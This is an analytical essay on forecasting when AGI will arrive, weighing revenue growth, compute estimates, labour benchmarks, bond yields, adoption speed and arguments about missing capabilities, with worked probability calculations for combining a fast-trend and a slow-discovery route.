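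You and Bye offer two explanations for the boom. Coding agents may have crossed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025, as chatbots did with ChatGPT, in which case growth should slow once most programmers have one. Or each new level of ability may open another market, and growth could continue until AI has transformed the economy. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye call this a very naive forecast, but it implies that within about six years either growth will slow or AI will dramatically reshape the economy.

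The stall in OpenAI's revenue fits the first reading, but its customers may have moved to Anthropic. The two companies' combined revenue is therefore a better guide, and its growth hasn't yet slowed to anywhere near the rate Erdil's argument requires.

### Erdil's record

Erdil has openly acknowledged errors in his forecasts. In the November 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, his median estimate was 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, he recalled that he had also expected the leading labs to take about ten years to reach $30 billion or $100 billion in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in less than three years.

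| Date of forecast | Erdil's median | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | About 2063 | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs |
| Early 2025 | About 2055 | AI can do any job that a person could do remotely |
| April 2025 | About 2045 | Full automation of remote work |
| November 2026 | 2040 | Full automation |

The thresholds vary, which may explain why his forecasts in early 2025 were ten years apart. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that by full automation of remote work he meant "literally everything". If the latest threshold includes physical work, his view has changed by more than the difference in dates.

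Erdil changed his forecast because of revenue, which he called in the 2025 podcast the most informative evidence of the previous year and a much more objective measure than progress in mathematics. Society pays mathematicians very little in total, so automating their work would add little to the economy directly. He cared more about whether AI could carry out an ordinary plan and adapt when something went wrong. His example was a Claude model that took about 72 hours to get out of a cave near the start of a Pokémon game, even though it had been trained on countless guides to the game. Patel reports that by November 2026 Erdil expected AI to be able, within a year, to beat any video game on the online store Steam and fold laundry at roughly human speed. He has therefore seen rapid progress on the kind of ability he had said was lagging, but he still puts full automation fourteen years away.

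### As much computation as brains

Erdil's other argument for twenty years concerns computation rather than revenue. He doubts that AGI will be far faster and cheaper than a human worker from the start, although people who expect it soon often imagine that it will be. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at research tasks that take many steps. The advantage shrinks as AI moves on to abilities that evolution had longer to refine. He expects that by the time AI can do the last remote tasks, it will need at least as much computation as the brains of the people who do them now.

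Like Cotra, he takes 10¹⁵ operations per second for a brain, so the world's eight billion brains perform

8 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10²⁴ operations per second.

At the end of 2024, all Nvidia's data-centre chips together could do about 4 × 10²¹, or 2,000 times less. If prices keep falling at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in the mid-2040s. Spending $10 trillion a year would then pay for

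3 × 10²⁰ × 10¹³ ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 10²⁶ operations per second,

which is more than ten times the total for human brains. Erdil therefore treats twenty years as a sensible default for when AI work will overtake human work in economic importance.

But his premise is about people who do remote work, and his sum includes everyone, even farmers, babies and people who are asleep. Suppose half a billion people have jobs that they could do remotely and each works 2,000 hours a year. Averaged over the whole year, their brains perform about 10²³ operations per second for work, some 70 times less than the figure for all brains. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI found chip sales growing, it passes the smaller figure in 2028 and the larger one in 2033. Limits on chips and power around 2030 could delay the later date by years but would hardly affect the earlier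 one. The requirement could be higher, since labs use many of their chips for training and AI may be much less efficient than a brain at office work. Raising it tenfold would delay the date by two and a half years.

The argument works better as a check on revenue. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which matches Erdil's figure for a brain. In early 2025 he estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each such chip, which is close to world output per person. He found that this figure had hardly changed since ChatGPT came out, even though models had become far more capable. Revenue had grown because companies had bought more chips.

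This premise seems to have held. Four million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, growing 2.5-fold a year, would become about 18 million by August 2026. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market was then approaching $200 billion a year, so annual revenue per H100 equivalent was about $11,000. Either number could be off by half, but even this rough calculation would reveal a tenfold rise in revenue per chip.

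If revenue per chip stays where it is, reaching $20 trillion in revenue would require about 1.8 billion of these chips, a hundred times the present number. That would take five years at the present growth rate, and much longer if growth in the chip supply slows. AI may have become more useful even if revenue per chip has stayed flat, because competition between companies selling similar models can pass most of the benefit on to customers.

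### What AI does to paid work

In April 2025 Erdil fairly complained that no benchmark captured how well AI could automate remote work. Six months later, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which comes close to doing so. It tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as product design, architecture and video, for which clients had paid professionals more than $140,000 in total. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent of October 2025 met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

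Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Odds are easier to extrapolate than percentages, which have to level off near 100. The odds of an acceptable result rose from 1:39 to 7:10, a 27-fold gain. Another gain of that size at the same pace would take the score to 95% around the end of 2027.

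This is the most direct evidence against the economic case for AGI being decades away. Human evaluators judge the results, and the projects weren't designed for AI. But the index covers only the remote work that is easiest to hand to a stranger. A freelance project comes with a written brief and ends with a delivery, whereas much of an office job is working out what the brief should be. At a score of 41%, a client who can't judge the work also has to pay somebody to check it.

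To test models on something closer to a salaried job, Epoch AI gave them tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models scored 65% on average. A colleague had earlier tried to automate his own job, but AI failed every task, and he guessed that this would change by the end of the decade. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* describes research that found broad improvement across many workplace tasks and no sudden jumps.

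Programming is where companies use AI most, so it best shows what happens after a model does part of a job well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not keep up.

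A simple sum shows how both results can be true. If coding takes a fraction s of the work behind a release and AI makes it 2.8 times faster, releases speed up by

1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ 2.8).

This equals 1.3 when s is 36%. With the same s, even instant coding would speed up releases by only 56%, because somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and persuade people to use the product. Measuring only the code would therefore greatly overestimate the effect on the business.

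Employment has changed even less. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Fortune (2026) reports that a year later he had softened this and was describing automation as multiplying what workers produce. He cited the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something in total when it becomes cheaper to use. If AI does 90% of a job but demand for the work grows tenfold, there is still enough work for everyone who does that job now.

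Call centres ought to be an early exception, since chatbots can already do much of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. At the rate of decline since the peak, the industry would take about 36 years to lose half its jobs. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026) reports that in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, contact-centre and other outsourcing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their trade association.

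AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP. Its market is about $200 billion, less than 0.2% of world output. But if that market grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about $20 trillion in five years. The economic statistics could therefore look just as they do now five years before full automation, so they are weak evidence of whether AGI is five years away or twenty-five.

### What interest rates imply

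Bond markets offer another way to find out what people expect, since investors lose money when they are wrong. Shortly after ChatGPT came out, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that long-term interest rates ruled out a widespread belief in AGI within thirty years. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.)

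Their argument covers both good and bad outcomes. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect it to kill them. If people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract money. In a standard model,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction,

where "real" means after inflation and γ measures how fast extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With γ at 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% a year adds eight percentage points to the interest rate. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth raises future profits but also makes investors value distant profits less. Chow and colleagues found that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either the market expected no such AI for decades or it was badly wrong.

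Few people are certain of a date, so it helps to work out what an uncertain forecast implies. Take a bond that pays out in T years. Suppose there is a chance p that by then AI has either killed everyone or made people so rich that the payment is worth almost nothing to them. The bond is worth 1 − p as much as it would otherwise be, and its yield rises by

−ln(1 − p) ÷ T,

which is roughly the average hazard rate. Someone who gives AGI of this kind a 90% chance within 30 years should demand 7.7 extra percentage points on a 30-year bond. The expert panel's forecast, about 50% by 2057, adds 2.3 points.

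In January 2023, American 30-year inflation-protected bonds yielded about 1.5%. If 2.3 points of that came from AGI, the rate without it would have been negative. So the argument counts against a median near 2050 as well as one near 2030, provided AGI would make money almost worthless. More likely, most bond investors weren't thinking about AGI at all. Or they may have expected AI that does office work without ending scarcity, which would affect rates much less.

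Yields have risen since then, to around 2.5% by mid-2025. The theory predicts that growing belief in AGI would raise yields, but government borrowing and tighter monetary policy raise them too. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tried to isolate the effect of AI by looking at American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means investors expected slower growth than before, or thought an extreme outcome (extinction or abundance) less likely.

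It would be odd for impressive new models to make AGI seem less likely, unless investors had expected even more from them. The study's two years also contain few major releases, and other news moved bond prices in the same weeks. The study is fair evidence that bond investors were not steadily coming to expect AGI, but it ends before the mathematics results and revenue growth of 2026. Markets are also poor at correcting an underestimate of AGI's chances. An investor who is sure of AGI in 2030 can bet on it by borrowing at a fixed rate, but the bet may take years to pay off, and the winnings would arrive when money matters less.

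### Slow adoption

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect the effects of AI to arrive gradually even if its abilities do not. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), they call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of it automating AI research. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

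Electricity is the usual precedent. Two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to supply half. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around the motors before they gained much from them. The motors already worked well, so an economist who judged them by productivity statistics in 1900 would have underestimated them.

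Participants in an Epoch AI podcast about 2040 see little sign of such a delay. One of them thinks AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the obstacles people predicted haven't appeared. The labs' revenue supports this view, but the call-centre figures support Kapoor and colleagues. Adoption therefore seems to be quick where one employee can start using a tool and slow where a company has to reorganise its staff.

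Slow adoption can be evidence about when AGI will arrive, depending on its cause, but different causes can look the same from outside. A hospital may leave an AI system unused because the law requires a doctor's signature, which has no bearing on how good the system is. It may also do so because the system forgets last week's decisions, which is direct evidence of a missing ability.

Companies with few obstacles to using AI should help show whether its limited ability or slow adoption is holding back its economic effects. AI labs have strong reasons to use their own models, understand them better than anyone and don't need a regulator's permission to use them. Yet people at Google DeepMind still had a hand in most code changes, which habit is unlikely to explain. Limited ability also partly explains the slow growth in software releases, because people have to review AI's code when they can't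 trust AI to review it. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes more unusual tests of AI's ability, including a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Experiments like these are more useful for forecasting when AGI will arrive than statistics for the whole economy, because the owners have already agreed to let AI try the work.

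The adoption of electricity may also be a poor guide to the adoption of AGI itself. Electric motors needed a new kind of factory, but a system that could do everything a remote worker does would fit into an existing job, and companies take on new staff in weeks without redesigning anything. Companies have to reorganise around today's AI partly because it does only some of a job, so delays in adopting it are weak evidence of how long they would take to adopt AGI. Laws, professional licences and customers' distrust would still slow adoption.

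Even then, the economic effects could lag. Matthew Barnett, who had some of the shortest timelines at Epoch AI, said in the 2025 podcast that he was only 70–80% sure that AI as good as people at everything, and fairly cheap to run, would push growth above 30% a year. His median was 10 to 15 years for the abilities and 20 or slightly more for the growth. Erdil's median for growth of just 5% a year was about 35 years. Treating these growth dates as AGI forecasts adds years of adoption to the wait for the technology. The expert panel's 2050 date is less affected, because its question requires a product to be on sale, whether or not anyone buys it.

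Slow adoption could still delay AGI by limiting what labs can spend on computing. Labs pay for it with revenue and with money from investors who hope for more revenue. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects about half of the cost to come due by the end of 2030. That averages over $100 billion a year, more than the company now earns. If hospitals, banks and governments take ten years to reorganise around AI, Anthropic may not be able to pay for the computing it has ordered, which would slow the research that depends on it.

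## Whether today's methods lack something AGI needs

A forecaster can accept every trend so far and still expect AGI around 2050 if they think those trends don't lead to AGI. On this view, AI is improving fast at mathematics, code and other work with clear answers, and may soon outdo everyone at it. But AGI also needs abilities that present methods don't produce, and nobody can use progress in other areas to predict when researchers will discover how to produce them. Similarly, nobody in 1880 could have used steady improvements in balloons to predict when aeroplanes would arrive.

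Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 exchange with his fellow AI safety researcher Abram Demski, gives the argument in steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms.
2. A computer doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. Before we look at the evidence, AGI is therefore probably a long way off.
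3. There is no strong evidence that people already have all or most of the ideas.
4. We should therefore be fairly uncertain about the date, though recent progress makes an early one somewhat more likely.
5. That kind of uncertainty spreads the probability over many decades.

Benson-Tilsen gave the labs' current work less than a 4% chance of producing AGI by 2030, and had earlier put his median date for AGI around 2075. Demski put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 60%.

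Demski thinks the second step proves too much, because engineers who try to build bridges out of steel quite reliably succeed. He objects to the third step by pointing out that he can talk to his computer as he would to a person. Benson-Tilsen replies that fluent conversation turned out to need less general intelligence than people had assumed, so it is weaker evidence than it would have seemed in 2015.

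That reply is reasonable, and one could extend it to the mathematical proofs of 2026. But someone who uses it after every achievement can never be proved wrong. The argument is useful for forecasting only if its supporters say in advance what AI will remain unable to do.

### What 76% of researchers doubted

Most AI researchers seem to share some of Benson-Tilsen's doubt. In a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made the same prediction about language models a few weeks earlier, Fortune (2025) reports.

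Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and AAAI (2025) warns about this self-selection. Only 31% answered the questions on robotics, for example. A larger problem is that the question is about *scaling*, which is only part of what labs do. Demski counts two big changes of method in recent years. In 2022, labs began training models on human ratings of their answers, and in 2024 they began training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. Someone who expects another such change every two years could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI by 2032.

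At that rate, a median of 2050 implies AGI is about twelve changes away. Benson-Tilsen would say these are the wrong kind of change. He thinks most researchers never have the kind of idea that is missing, and a great one has it once or twice in a lifetime, so giving researchers ten times as much free time won't produce such ideas ten times as fast. Demski doubts this, because many algorithms get ten or a hundred times faster through a series of small improvements.

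### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel suggests that the missing ability is continual learning, or getting better at a job by doing it. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After every mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes better instructions for the next one. Nobody would learn to play like this, but it is roughly how people have to teach a language model. The model may pick up a user's preferences during a session, but it loses most of them when the session ends.

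Patel predicted that companies would therefore keep hiring people for tasks that models could technically do. He thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared if AI progress had stopped in June 2025. He gave even odds that AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as quickly as a person by 2032.

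Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that this is a difference of degree. People learn at work mainly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, and a model could do the same through reinforcement learning. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he sees both improving. A co-author of *AI 2027* expected models to learn on the job by the end of 2028, because automated research would speed up the search for a method.

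Some of the gap came from poor memory handling. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that players must work out as they play, without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the software let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress old material instead of losing it.

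A game is much shorter than the six months Patel would give a new video editor to learn what his audience likes. He had also criticised this kind of compression, because a summary often leaves out the reason for a decision. So the 2026 result is good evidence about learning within a session but weak evidence about learning over months. Even if Patel is right about the gap, it doesn't support a forecast near 2050, since he gave even odds that it would close by 2032. He argues that once models can learn at work, thousands of copies could pool what they learn in different jobs, and progress would jump.

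### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A person can often solve a new kind of problem after seeing a few examples, whereas a model may need thousands. If this is a basic limit, AI will do well wherever labs can collect a lot of data and badly everywhere else.

Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many. These figures give a rough idea of the gap in learning efficiency. The gap is also a reason to expect sudden progress, because a method that learned as efficiently as a person, with that much computation, would produce a system far more capable than any person.

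Demski changed his mind about this limit because of the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. The best entries matched GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen answered that GPT-2 is much worse than a person. Demski replied that the teams had small budgets, and that if the limit were fundamental, they should not have reached even GPT-2's level. I think the result rules out the most extreme version of the claim, but GPT-2 could barely write a coherent story, so most of the gap between models and people remains unexplained.

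### ARC-AGI as a test case

François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure this ability. He thinks of intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so the tests use puzzles that people find easy without training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in version 2. Version 3 consists of the games described above. ARC Prize (2026), which runs the tests, says these games reward exploring efficiently and setting one's own goals.

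| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup with fuller memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | Under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The March figure is from the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both November scores are from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model on the standard setup carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup preserves the model's reasoning and compresses long conversations.

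Optimists can say the gap has closed. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so within a game it learned from less experience than people did. ARC Prize also found that the model worked out the rules of each unfamiliar game and wrote them as a compact set of logical statements in its own shorthand.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the near-perfect score depended on the software around the model. Strands Agents, which makes such software, likewise reports that its product raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 99.95%. But people take the test with their memories intact, so a setup that preserves the model's memory seems fair. The standard score is still informative because it shows how well a model does when it must choose what to write down. A model would have to do this constantly in a job that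 lasts for years, since no model can keep everything in its context for that long.

Sceptics can say that the benchmark had become a target. Hidden test games stop a lab from training on the answers, but not from building thousands of similar games for practice. Competitors also turned the test into something AI was already good at. The June prize went to a small model that treated each game as a programming problem. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition score on version 2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) calls the model a genuine advance and takes its use of symbols as vindication of an approach he has campaigned for over many years. He adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and expects many failures on open-ended work. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam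 falhas* (2026) reports that users were complaining of failures within days of the perfect score.

Both sides may be right. If AI still needs practice with each new format, version 4 of ARC-AGI will start near zero, as version 3 did. But AI is catching up faster each time. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in May that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on version 2. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to Mowshowitz. On version 3, AI caught up in eight months. A gap that closes within a year or so of being measured is a poor reason to expect AGI as late as 2050, unless the economy contains thousands of such gaps and labs have to close them one at a time.

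Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, suspects that today's methods lack something AGI needs. Labs pay companies to build environments where models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if the labs were close to a system that learns as people do, since it could learn Excel on the job. The labs may want the revenue now, but the spending suggests that they aren't counting on such a system next year.

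### Forming new concepts

Benson-Tilsen cares most about what he calls "originariness", the ability to come up with an idea without copying it. He argues that a child forms the idea of a chair largely alone and attaches the word later, while a language model gets the idea from what people have written. Writing leaves out nearly all the false starts and half-ideas that led to a discovery, so he doubts that a model can learn from it how to discover things. He predicts that AI will keep mastering tasks without becoming much more creative, and so won't do the science that AGI requires.

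Demski cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could then sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thinks the model only attached a label to ideas it already had. Demski thinks this objection sounds like picking whatever AI hasn't done yet and calling it fundamental.

AI's 2026 proofs count against part of Benson-Tilsen's case. In 2025, even Demski complained that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic error, and that newer models only made the error harder to spot. Computer-checked proofs of famous problems have made that complaint obsolete. Demski also took Benson-Tilsen to expect that models in 2027 would still be unable to write an original research paper. If Demski read him correctly, AI has already proved that prediction wrong.

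But a proof can be new without containing a new concept. Demski himself describes a limit, the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, which is everything that follows from combining what people already know. Benson-Tilsen could argue that the proofs fall within it. A better test would be whether mathematicians adopt definitions that AI invented and find them useful on problems the AI never saw. That takes years to judge, so no one can settle the question in 2026.

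### Judgement without quick feedback

Benson-Tilsen also suggests why judgement might lag. Evolution tested each change to our genes over a whole life, so it could favour mental habits whose benefits appear after twenty years. Labs mostly reward models for short tasks. We would then expect AI to keep improving at work a computer can mark, but to lag at choosing a research direction or running a department. METR's finding that models designed no useful AI evaluations fits this prediction, while AI's success at forecasting world events counts somewhat against it.

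The gap would shrink if skills learned on tasks that can be graded quickly carried over to slow, messy ones. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra notes that no good benchmarks measure this transfer, because testers would need to know what the model was trained on, and outsiders don't.

Slow feedback may also be less of a handicap for AI than for people. A manager who makes one big hiring decision a year sees ten results in a decade. If 10,000 copies of a model each made one such decision, the lab could collect 10,000 results after a year. The lab would still have to wait that year and get companies to share the data, but neither would take until 2050.

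### Physical skill

The robotics chapter of the AAAI report presents the view that intelligence depends on having a body in a real environment. On this view, text leaves out everyday knowledge that writers assume readers have, and a system that only watches videos can't learn how to act. If this is right, AI without a body should lack common sense even in desk work.

ARC-AGI-3 is mild evidence against this. Models learned how unfamiliar worlds worked by acting in them, though the worlds were simple and virtual. AAAI itself concedes that AI doesn't strictly need a body to learn about cause and effect, and sees no intrinsic obstacle to robots with human-level abilities.

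Robots learn slowly because real-world trials take time and money. That could add years to the AI researchers' forecast of 2047, which covers physical tasks, but it is not a good reason for the expert panel's forecast of 2050, which does not cover them.

### Multiplying ten steps

Even someone who thinks each gap will probably close may doubt that they will all close in time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, quantify this doubt. They set a high bar, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and list ten things that must happen first. For each, they estimate the chance that it happens by 2043 if the earlier ones have. Their estimates range from 16% to 95%, and the product is 0.4%.

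They give 60% to finding the algorithms, 40% to training AI quickly enough on tasks that need real-world experience, and 16% to running it for no more than $25 an hour. These three probabilities multiply to 3.8%, while those for the other seven conditions, which include avoiding a major war, multiply to about 10%, equivalent to 72% each. Raising the first three to 90% each would therefore lift the overall probability only to 7.6%, so a large part of the pessimism comes from conditions unrelated to missing abilities.

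Multiplying is correct if each estimate really does take the earlier successes into account, but this is hard to do well. Suppose there are ten steps and each, taken alone, has a 60% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Now suppose the steps share a cause. In half of all possible futures AI research goes well and each step has a 90% chance, and in the other half each has 30%. Every step still has a 60% chance on its own, but the chance of all ten is

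0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.3¹⁰ = 17%.

The product is higher because each success is a sign that research is going well. If the earlier steps succeed, the second step has a 75% chance, the third 84% and the fourth 88%. A forecaster who used 60% for every step would get an answer nearly thirty times too low.

Alternative routes have a similar effect. If each step can happen in either of two ways, the results are as follows.

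| Ten steps | One route for each | Two routes for each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.6% | 17% |
| Sharing a cause | 17% | 45% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge the first problem, and say they raised their estimates for later steps to allow for earlier successes. The second is more damaging, because progress on some of their steps can make up for a lack of progress on others. Better algorithms, for example, reduce the need for cheap chips. Suppose the cost of running AI depends on the sum of five such factors, each with an independent, even chance of being better than average. The chance that all five are better than average is 3%, but the chance that their sum is better than average is 50%. AI that had automated AI research might also find quicker ways to complete the remaining steps. One of the two accepts that this might even lead to AI that can teach children to swim, a skill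 he otherwise finds it hard to imagine AI learning by trial and error.

People with short timelines can make the opposite mistake by treating different routes to AGI as independent. Five independent routes, each with a 20% chance of working, give a 67% chance that at least one works. If all five need the same missing idea, the chance may be only 20%.

### What a lasting gap would look like

To show that a gap is real, those who claim it exists would have to name it in advance and describe a test. The gap would then have to persist despite both better memory software and a serious attempt by the labs to train it away, which the ARC-AGI-3 gap did not. Patel's bets come closest to this standard because they have dates. If AI still can't do a small business's taxes at the end of 2028, after labs have had years of strong commercial reasons to teach it, its inability to learn on the job will look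 like a much deeper problem.

A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast proposed testing more generally whether models trained in more practice environments pick up new tasks faster, without further training. If they do, the piecemeal training that Patel criticises may be teaching models how to learn. A lab could test this by excluding a few dozen kinds of office work from training and counting how many examples each new model needs to match a competent new employee.

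Suppose an employee needs 20 examples and today's best model needs 10,000 (both numbers are invented). If the model's number halved every year, it would reach the employee's in about nine years, around 2035. If it stayed near 10,000 for several generations of models, each trained with many times more computation than the last, we could infer little from the trends in mathematics and code about when AGI will arrive.

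## How to weigh a trend against doubt about the route

Few forecasters can be sure whether today's methods will lead to AGI, so most need a way to weigh a trend that would reach AGI within a few years against real doubt that it will do so at all. Sarma and colleagues call the question of whether these methods are enough "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". They report that people who think the present approach is sufficient expect AGI by the early 2030s, while those who think it will hit fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later.

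The usual way to handle structural uncertainty, which is doubt about which model is right rather than about the numbers inside one, is to keep both models and give each a probability. Splitting the difference between these views would give a date of about 2040, which neither view makes especially likely.

### A forecast with two routes

Let w be the probability that present methods are enough. Then

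chance of AGI by a given year = w × (chance by then on the trend route) + (1 − w) × (chance by then on the slow route).

The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that in December 2026 the median time to AGI on the trend route is three years, which means a chance of about 21% each year. On the slow route, AGI needs discoveries whose timing nobody can predict. Its chance is a constant 3% a year, which puts the median near 2050 and is close to the hazard rate that the expert panel's forecast implies for the 2040s.

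A forecaster who gives the trend route 20% reaches even odds in late 2042, when

0.2 × 97% + 0.8 × 38% = 50%.

One who gives it 50% gets there at the start of 2034:

0.5 × 81% + 0.5 × 19% = 50%.

The table shows the overall median for other yearly chances on the slow route.

| Probability of the trend route | Slow route 1% a year | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2073 | 2050 | 2042 | 2036 |
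| 35% | 2053 | 2041 | 2037 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2037 | 2035 | 2034 | 2032 |

A forecaster can therefore give the trend route a 20% chance and keep a median of 2050 only if the yearly chance of AGI on the slow route is near 2%, which would put that route's own median at about 2061. People who say "2050, because the current approach probably won't work" often seem to have skipped this calculation. If 2050 is their date for a world where the current approach fails, their overall date should be earlier.

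In the bottom row, the slow route makes little difference. If the trend route has a 50% chance, a median of 2050 would require the slow route to have roughly a one in 5,000 chance each year, which nobody defends. Most of the dispute about 2050 is therefore about whether to give the trend route a chance of something like 10%, 20% or 50%.

Two routes may be too few, since Sarma and colleagues also describe a middle group who think deep learning needs a few targeted improvements and expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. Suppose we give the trend route a 30% probability, this middle route 40% with a median of 13 years, and a wholly new approach 30% with a median of 35 years. The overall median is then 2037, the same as in the two-route version with 35% on the trend route.

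### Moving the weight with evidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change when new evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the trend route is right ÷ its chance if the trend route is wrong).

A 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4. Evidence that is four times as likely if the trend route is right as if it is wrong raises those odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. In the illustration, this moves the median from 2042 to 2034.

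Suppose a forecaster gives the trend route a 20% chance of being right. They think the chance that some model will learn an unfamiliar office job next year from a few dozen examples is 40% if the route is right and 10% if it is wrong, a ratio of four. If a model does this, their confidence in the route rises from 20% to 50%. If none does, it falls only to about 14%, because even supporters of the route thought it would probably take longer.

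Few results are this informative. Sarma and colleagues point out that people on both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising. If another year of rapid gains has a 90% chance on the trend route and a 75% chance on the slow one, seeing those gains raises a 20% probability for the trend route to only 23%. Both sides would learn more from how very expensive training runs affect performance on unfamiliar tasks, cause-and-effect reasoning and long projects.

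People also have to judge these chances as they stood before the result, because after the proofs of 2026 it is easy to say that AI was always going to master mathematics first. The AI researchers whose median forecast for a famous open problem was 2054 evidently hadn't expected such proofs so soon. For anyone who shared their view, the proofs should count for more than the continuation of a trend everyone foresaw.

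Years without AGI are evidence too. In the illustration, the trend route has a 69% chance of producing AGI by the end of 2031, and the slow route 14%. Someone who starts with 50% on the trend route and sees no AGI by then should lower that to 27%. Over those five years, their median moves eleven years later, from 2034 to 2045.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains the logic with a red button. A coin toss has decided whether the button makes a popping sound on 80% of presses or on 1%. Before anyone presses it, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. After one silent press, the button is probably the 1% kind, and the chance of a pop on the next press drops to 14%. Davidson also shows that people who don't update their weights on the two possibilities contradict themselves, because they give different probabilities for the same event depending on how someone asks.

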